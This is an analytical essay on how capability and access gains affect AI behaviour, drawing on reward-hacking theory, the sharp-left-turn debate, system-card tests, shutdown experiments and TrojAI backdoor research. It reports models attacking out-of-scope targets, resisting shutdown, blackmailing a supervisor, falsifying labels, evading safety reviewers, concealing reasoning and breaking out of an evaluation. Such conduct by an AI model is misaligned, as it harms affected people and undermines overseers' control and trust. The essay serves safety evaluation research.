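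Suppose an agent has 1,000 policies and at first is equally likely to use any of them. Of these, 500 are good and get 1 on both the proxy reward and the true reward. Another 499 are useless and get 0 on both. The last one exploits a flaw and gets a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

| λ | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
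| 2 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 45% | 1.44 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 86% | 1.86 | −0.71 |

At first, more optimization raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Past a certain point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward collapses. The agent encounters no new situation in any row, so the failure comes from capability, without a distribution shift.

The theorems apply to an agent that actually maximizes its proxy. Developers often stop training early and freeze the model, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such frozen systems are safe to future work. They also assume that the designer writes the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that updating the proxy as the agent works might avoid the problem. If so, the company should revise the purchasing agent's reward each time it trains the agent further.

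### The sharp left turn

The sharp left turn would be a far larger gain than change D. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that some AI system will eventually generalize so well beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its good behavior to fail at the same time.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, so they evolved hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so. When their human descendants became able to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but kept enjoying food and invented condoms.

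Soares also argues that skills should carry over better than goals because accurate thinking is useful for nearly every purpose. Many kinds of training therefore push a system toward it, but no comparable force pushes the system toward its developers' goals. A more capable system also has more reason to drop habits that get in its way, such as accepting shutdown. He says he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, and points out that humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

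He expects systems to do better on tests of good behavior right up to the turn, so he doesn't count good results as evidence against his view. He accepts that this is inconvenient. Few observations could change his mind in time, though he says a better technical understanding of intelligence could.

#### Pope's objection and Byrnes's reply

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews the debate that followed. According to Byrnes, the researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution provides no evidence for a sharp turn. In Pope's view, humans advanced suddenly because they could pass on far more of what they learned than other animals could. Language models already absorb human knowledge on a large scale, so he expects no similar leap from them.

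Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out two of the three things that progress requires. Besides passing ideas on, people select the ones that make sense and build on them without limit. In his view, the public models of the time could not yet do this to any significant degree without human help, because what they worked out in a conversation didn't change their permanent knowledge. His argument requires that models gain this ability at some point, but it doesn't depend on when.

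Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who built the human brain 100,000 years ago, tested it in Africa and left. She gave people a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore, which served them well there. When she returns, she finds ice cream and video games. Human brains are much the same, but people have used them to create a world she never tested them in. He calls this a "self-generated distribution shift".

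#### Changed models and new situations in the debate

The sharp left turn combines several changes that fall under different definitions. The classifications below are inferences from those definitions, except for the self-generated shift, which is Byrnes's description.

| Part of the story | What changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces much more general skills | The model | No distribution shift |
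| The system works in fields far from its training | Its inputs | Covariate shift outside the support, if the designers' standard stays the same |
| The system invents new technologies | Its inputs and options, through its own actions | Self-generated shift |
| The system keeps what it has learned | Its notes or its weights | New inputs if it keeps notes, a new model if its weights change |

In the evolution analogy, the step from ape to human was a change of model, and condoms were a new situation that came later. In Ev's story, the design of the brain stays fixed, so the model doesn't change at the level of the species. Each person still learns a great deal in a lifetime, so a single adult's "weights" do change.

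Treating memory as part of the state also allows a prediction in Ev's case. The fixed part includes people's inborn drives as well as their ability to learn, and those drives persisted. Ev could have predicted that people would still like sweet things, though she couldn't have foreseen ice cream. Developers who knew what stayed constant in a system that keeps learning could make similarly limited predictions.

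Optimists think good behavior may generalize further than skills do. In Byrnes's summary of their case, people can have preferences about things nobody knows how to do. For example, most people are firmly against making a super-plague but have no idea how to make one, and an AI could learn that preference long before it learned the biology. This is the second premise of the covariate shift argument, that the right action is already settled before the gain in capability. Byrnes answers that an AI can know what people want without being robustly motivated to do it, especially after it has revised its own ideas many times.

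A reader of Byrnes's review hoped that methods that worked on one model would probably work on the next if each was only about 10% more capable than the last. Byrnes replied that he was describing a system that becomes more capable by learning on its own, rather than a series of larger models. The abrupt falls that Pan and colleagues found are another reason for caution, since modest increases in size sometimes produced a different strategy.

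The speed of the change determines how much developers can learn by retesting. If the new skills appear within one training run, tests between releases will come too late, so developers will have to test during the run. Byrnes expects a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years. That would leave time to rerun old tests on each new version, but those tests can't include options the system hasn't invented yet.

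## Experiments that vary a model's power or capability

Developers who test a system before and after a gain in power can tell the classifications apart only if they know what stayed fixed. Three comparisons matter most:

| Comparison | Weights | What the model observes | If the results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible access | Same | Its new access | The same policy is responding to a new input |
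| Hidden access | Same | Nothing new at first | The same action now has other consequences |
| New model | Different | Same as before | The policy has changed, without a distribution shift |

Visible access is a covariate shift if the designers' standard stays the same, and hidden access is a concept shift if it makes a previously correct action wrong. Many published experiments on language models resemble the first or third comparison, but the only examples of the second seem to be accidents.

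### Access that the model can observe

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 fictional office scenarios and collected 628,653 samples. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each scenario gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, the model was an assistant that chose which messages a chief executive would see, and it could suppress a message recommending its replacement.

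They varied twelve features of the scenarios independently. Some are close to power or authority: whether people would review the model's actions, whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose, and whether the instructions told the model to act independently or to consult people. Others had little to do with power, such as the date. They then estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

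P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − ... − c₁₂))

Here b sets the base rate for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. The regression measures effects in odds, so a feature that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, and a 33% rate to about 50%.

Instructions about independence had one of the largest effects, along with stated goals, conflicts between the model's goals and people's, and explicit instructions to avoid misbehavior. Whether the action would work had only a small effect, and the effect of human review was inconsistent.

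The small effect of success is some evidence against a simple treacherous turn. Suppose a model misbehaves only if its goals conflict with people's, nobody is watching and the action will work, and each condition holds independently in half of the runs. It would misbehave in a quarter of the runs in which the action works and in none of the others. Success would then have a large effect, even though it is only one of three conditions.

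Järviniemi and colleagues are cautious about this finding. They don't know whether the models believed what the scenario implied about success, and the hints about success were subtler than the paragraphs about threats and conflicts. The opportunities were also minor, and a model that ignores a chance to hide one message might still take a chance to escape human control.

The study sorted models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend of more capable models responding more to strategic features such as opportunities. We might expect such a trend because a model has to recognize an opportunity before it can exploit it. The more capable groups were more sensitive to goal conflict, but this may be harmless. In one scenario, Claude models failed to send an urgent email mainly when there was a conflict, but they often held off to ask the user for clarification. The most capable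 group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

#### Choosing scenarios after seeing the results

Misbehavior was so rare in the first versions of these scenarios that the researchers had to revise them to produce any. Such revisions can make a detail of the scenario seem to affect misbehavior when it doesn't. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat to the model and runs each 20 times, and the true rate of misbehavior is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 15% or more by luck. If the team reruns that version without the threat, the rate will probably fall back toward 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the higher rate.

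To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This makes comparisons between features fairer. But the scenarios still aren't typical of ordinary use, so the overall rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in practice.

#### Stated limits

A clear statement of what a model may do can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a test by AISI. Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real target.

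Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they ruled out that access more explicitly. The odds fell by a factor of about 34. The weights and the simulated internet were the same in both conditions. AISI had removed an ambiguity about permission, so the test shows how much a fixed policy can depend on a stated limit, but not what happens when a model gains access it never had.

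A similar ambiguity may have contributed to real harm. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during one of its cyber evaluations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Agents in the evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, partly so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions, and Willison notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of the rest. AISI didn't run a matching group of agents with clearer instructions, so the incident alone can't show how much the unclear instructions mattered.

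The same change in authority can also affect two models differently. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work, with and without a policy that told them when to get the user's approval. With the policy, Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A developer who measured the policy's effect on Sol and assumed it would be the same for Astra would have greatly overestimated it.

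Most of these tests restrict a model or clarify its limits. Tests that increase a model's real access are easier to find in research on skill. For example, AISI has found that giving agents a larger compute budget changes their measured capability, but this finding doesn't show whether it also changes how well they respect limits.

#### Shutdown tests

According to Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

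Clearer instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tested three leading models with the strengthened request. Resistance disappeared when they also explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A system that cared mainly about its own survival would presumably have resisted more in that case.

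Thorstad thinks these results give little reason to expect resistance when a system's actions would be catastrophic, because the test used only one task, the task involved no significant harm, and clearer instructions removed the resistance. He adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is true once the instructions ask for compliance, but all three models resisted in the original test.

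These experiments changed only the instructions, so they don't measure the effect of added power. To measure it, a tester could give the same model the same shutdown notice in two conditions, one with a shutdown script it can edit and one with the script visibly locked. The tester would have to count attempted edits, since a model can't succeed in editing a locked script. If the model tried much more often when the script was editable, that would be evidence that it responds to its power.

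An experiment by Lynch and colleagues could be adapted in the same way. They gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails that implied a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The emails about the affair gave the model power over the supervisor, so a version without them would show what it does with the same motive but without that power.

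#### Attempts to produce a treacherous turn

The evaluation team of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on hidden behavior in AI models, also tried to produce a treacherous turn in small agents. The team built simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented an observer, and the reward favored cooperating at first and defecting later. No treacherous turn arose naturally from reinforcement learning in the environments they explored (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report).

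However, the team could easily train such behavior into an agent, either by having it imitate examples or by poisoning its training data. In another TrojAI environment, which illustrates poisoning, an agent crosses a grid toward a goal while avoiding lava squares. When it sees five lava squares in the shape of a cross, the trainers reward it for entering them. The resulting policy behaves well until a cross appears. Since the lava is placed at random, a cross can appear by chance, though rarely.

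So even a small network can implement a policy of behaving well until a cue appears. The failure to produce a turn in small agents is weak evidence about language models. An agent that learns by trial and error has to defect successfully by chance before the reward can reinforce defection, and these agents may never have done so. A language model has already learned from its training text what observers are and why someone might wait for them to leave.

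TrojAI also studied whether people can find a planted behavior before its trigger appears, as developers would want to do before giving a system new access. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights worked best on small models. Methods that search for the trigger did better as models grew, but Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs. The problem of removing a planted behavior completely without damaging the model's normal performance is still unsolved.

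### Access that the model cannot observe

No experiment seems to have deliberately given a language model new access without telling it and compared its behavior with that of an otherwise identical control group. The model's first actions would be the same on average in both groups, since its input would be the same. The experiment would be useful for measuring how soon the model notices that its actions have new effects, and whether it then stops, reports the change or exploits it.

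The closest real cases are the Claude incidents, in which models had an internet connection although their instructions stated that they had none. The incidents were unplanned, so they had no control group. AISI also had a smaller accident while testing how well models could break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected parts of the network without the preparatory work AISI had intended. Using this route was part of the exercise, so it provides no evidence about misconduct. But it suggests that a model exploring its surroundings can discover access that its instructions don't mention.

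AISI's simulated internet would make a proper experiment fairly easy. Two groups of runs could start with the same instructions, and the simulator could block an action in one group and allow it in the other. Any difference after the first response would show what the model does with power it discovers for itself.

### Different models on the same test

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra allow many comparisons of the third kind. Help Net Security reports that in the simulated company network, Astra reached its goal in every completed run and Sol failed every time. This shows a large gap in capability under the same conditions, but not that Astra could do the same to a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security staff defended the network.

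AISI also compared how the models behaved in simulations of cybersecurity exercises. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's rate is higher than the 12% that OpenAI gives for runs with ambiguous instructions, so it is safer to compare rates within one report than between the two.

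A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(completed attack, given an attempt)

A model can complete more attacks simply because it is more skilled. Suppose Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had finished 73% of its attempts while Sol finished 16%. The two models would be equally willing to attack, but the results would be almost exactly the ones AISI found. The difference in skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general.

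Astra, the model that attacked most often, also often asked for permission first. It asked more often than any other model, and Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Astra does better on most other tests of the same two models. All the results below except AISI's come from OpenAI's system card, which also includes a test by Apollo Research.

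| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted, off-limits service during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: caused a misaligned outcome in office work, without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
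| Apollo Research: falsified data labels | 36% of 100 runs | 0.17% of 10,000 runs |
| OpenAI: received a severe misconduct flag in coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two rows show opposite results, although both tests involve a hard cybersecurity task and a tempting target outside it, so more capability doesn't change conduct in the same direction on every test. OpenAI developed the second test after the Hugging Face incident in July and says it didn't build training environments to target that test. However, its training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Astra apparently generalized from that training to the planted service better than to AISI's simulated internet.

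The coding comparison has the most closely matched inputs. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, held each conversation fixed up to a point and had both models continue from there. Sol received 73 severe flags and Astra 34. Each model had its own system prompt, so the inputs weren't quite identical. Although Astra did better overall, it received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

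One of Astra's severe flags was for expanding another agent's access. A user had asked Astra to set up a recurring helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action across its connected services and turned off approval for individual actions, which was far more access than the job required.

#### Capability and everything else

Astra and Sol differ in capability, but OpenAI also changed the pretraining data, the safety training and the way it graded behavior during reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models therefore can't show how much of the change in behavior comes from capability.

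A developer would have to train two copies of one model to isolate capability, giving one extra training in skills and keeping everything about safety the same. The tests of Astra include no such experiment on a large language model. Pan and colleagues came closer with their small agents by varying network size while keeping the reward fixed.

OpenAI took one measurement of a single model as training changed it. It tracked how often Astra's written reasoning considered how people or software would grade or monitor the model, and found a slight increase during training that varied between sets of tasks. This measures what the model wrote rather than what it did, but the training is similar to change D, in which the purchasing agent's model receives further training.

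### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation was scored.

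An investigation of this kind can reconstruct what the agents did, but it can't separate the effects of new access from those of new skill. The agents gained access to outside systems partly because they had the skill to break out, and each could also benefit from what the others had found. Investigators observed only one combination of model, access and other agents. Separating the effects would require running the same agents in a properly sealed environment, and a weaker model in the environment with the flaw.

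OpenAI's later tests reproduce parts of the situation. The test with the planted service kept the hard tasks and gave each agent something off-limits to attack. Sol attacked it in more than half of the runs, so it didn't need hundreds of other agents around it to exceed its instructions. In a separate test, an agent assigned to browse the web found a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, compared with 27% and 0% for Astra. These tests let researchers study the temptation of an off-limits target separately from contact with other agents. Neither test repeats the breakout, so they can't determine how much each factor contributed to the original attack.

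### Tests that models recognize

Nearly all the power in these experiments is simulated, and models sometimes notice. OpenAI and Apollo Research counted how often a model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test:

| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding work at OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated coding work | Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work | Astra | 9.6% |
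| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | Astra | 50.6% |

Apollo concluded that, given these rates and its short testing period, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Part of the problem is that test recognition leaves fewer useful runs. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.3%. If the model recognized the test in half of those runs, only the other 500 are good evidence about real situations, and the limit rises to about 0.6%.

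The true loss of evidence may be larger because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

For the coding comparison, OpenAI checked whether voiced suspicion explained Astra's better conduct. Astra received 53% fewer severe flags across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, so such suspicion can't account for the improvement. OpenAI also had a model guess which of two versions of a task was the original. It chose the simulated Astra version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

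#### Which way suspicion pushes

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation, so AISI doesn't yet know how far the second possibility explains its attacks. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a target as fake, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real targets. But models from other developers, including Claude Mythos 5, have mistaken parts of real environments for simulations before acting, so a rule of attacking only fake targets would not reliably protect real ones.

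A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a particular problem in experiments on power, because a sudden gain in power can make the situation look like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that implying human review, or that an unsanctioned action would work, also affected how often Claude models voiced suspicion. These effects were about as large as those of threats and goal conflicts, which at most roughly doubled the odds that a model voiced suspicion.

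This could mislead a tester. Suppose that in 10% of runs a model suspects it is being tested, that a message about new power raises this share to 50%, and that power has no other effect on the model.

| Model | Misbehaves if suspicious | Misbehaves if not | Rate before the message | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless in tests | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 11% |
| Careful in tests | 2% | 20% | 18.2% | 11% |

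Neither model has responded to power, although the first seems to become almost three times as dangerous when it gains power and the second seems to become safer. To check whether a change is due to power, a tester could add a third group of runs with a message that is just as surprising but gives the model no new power. If the rate changes as much in that group, the model is probably reacting to the strangeness of the message.
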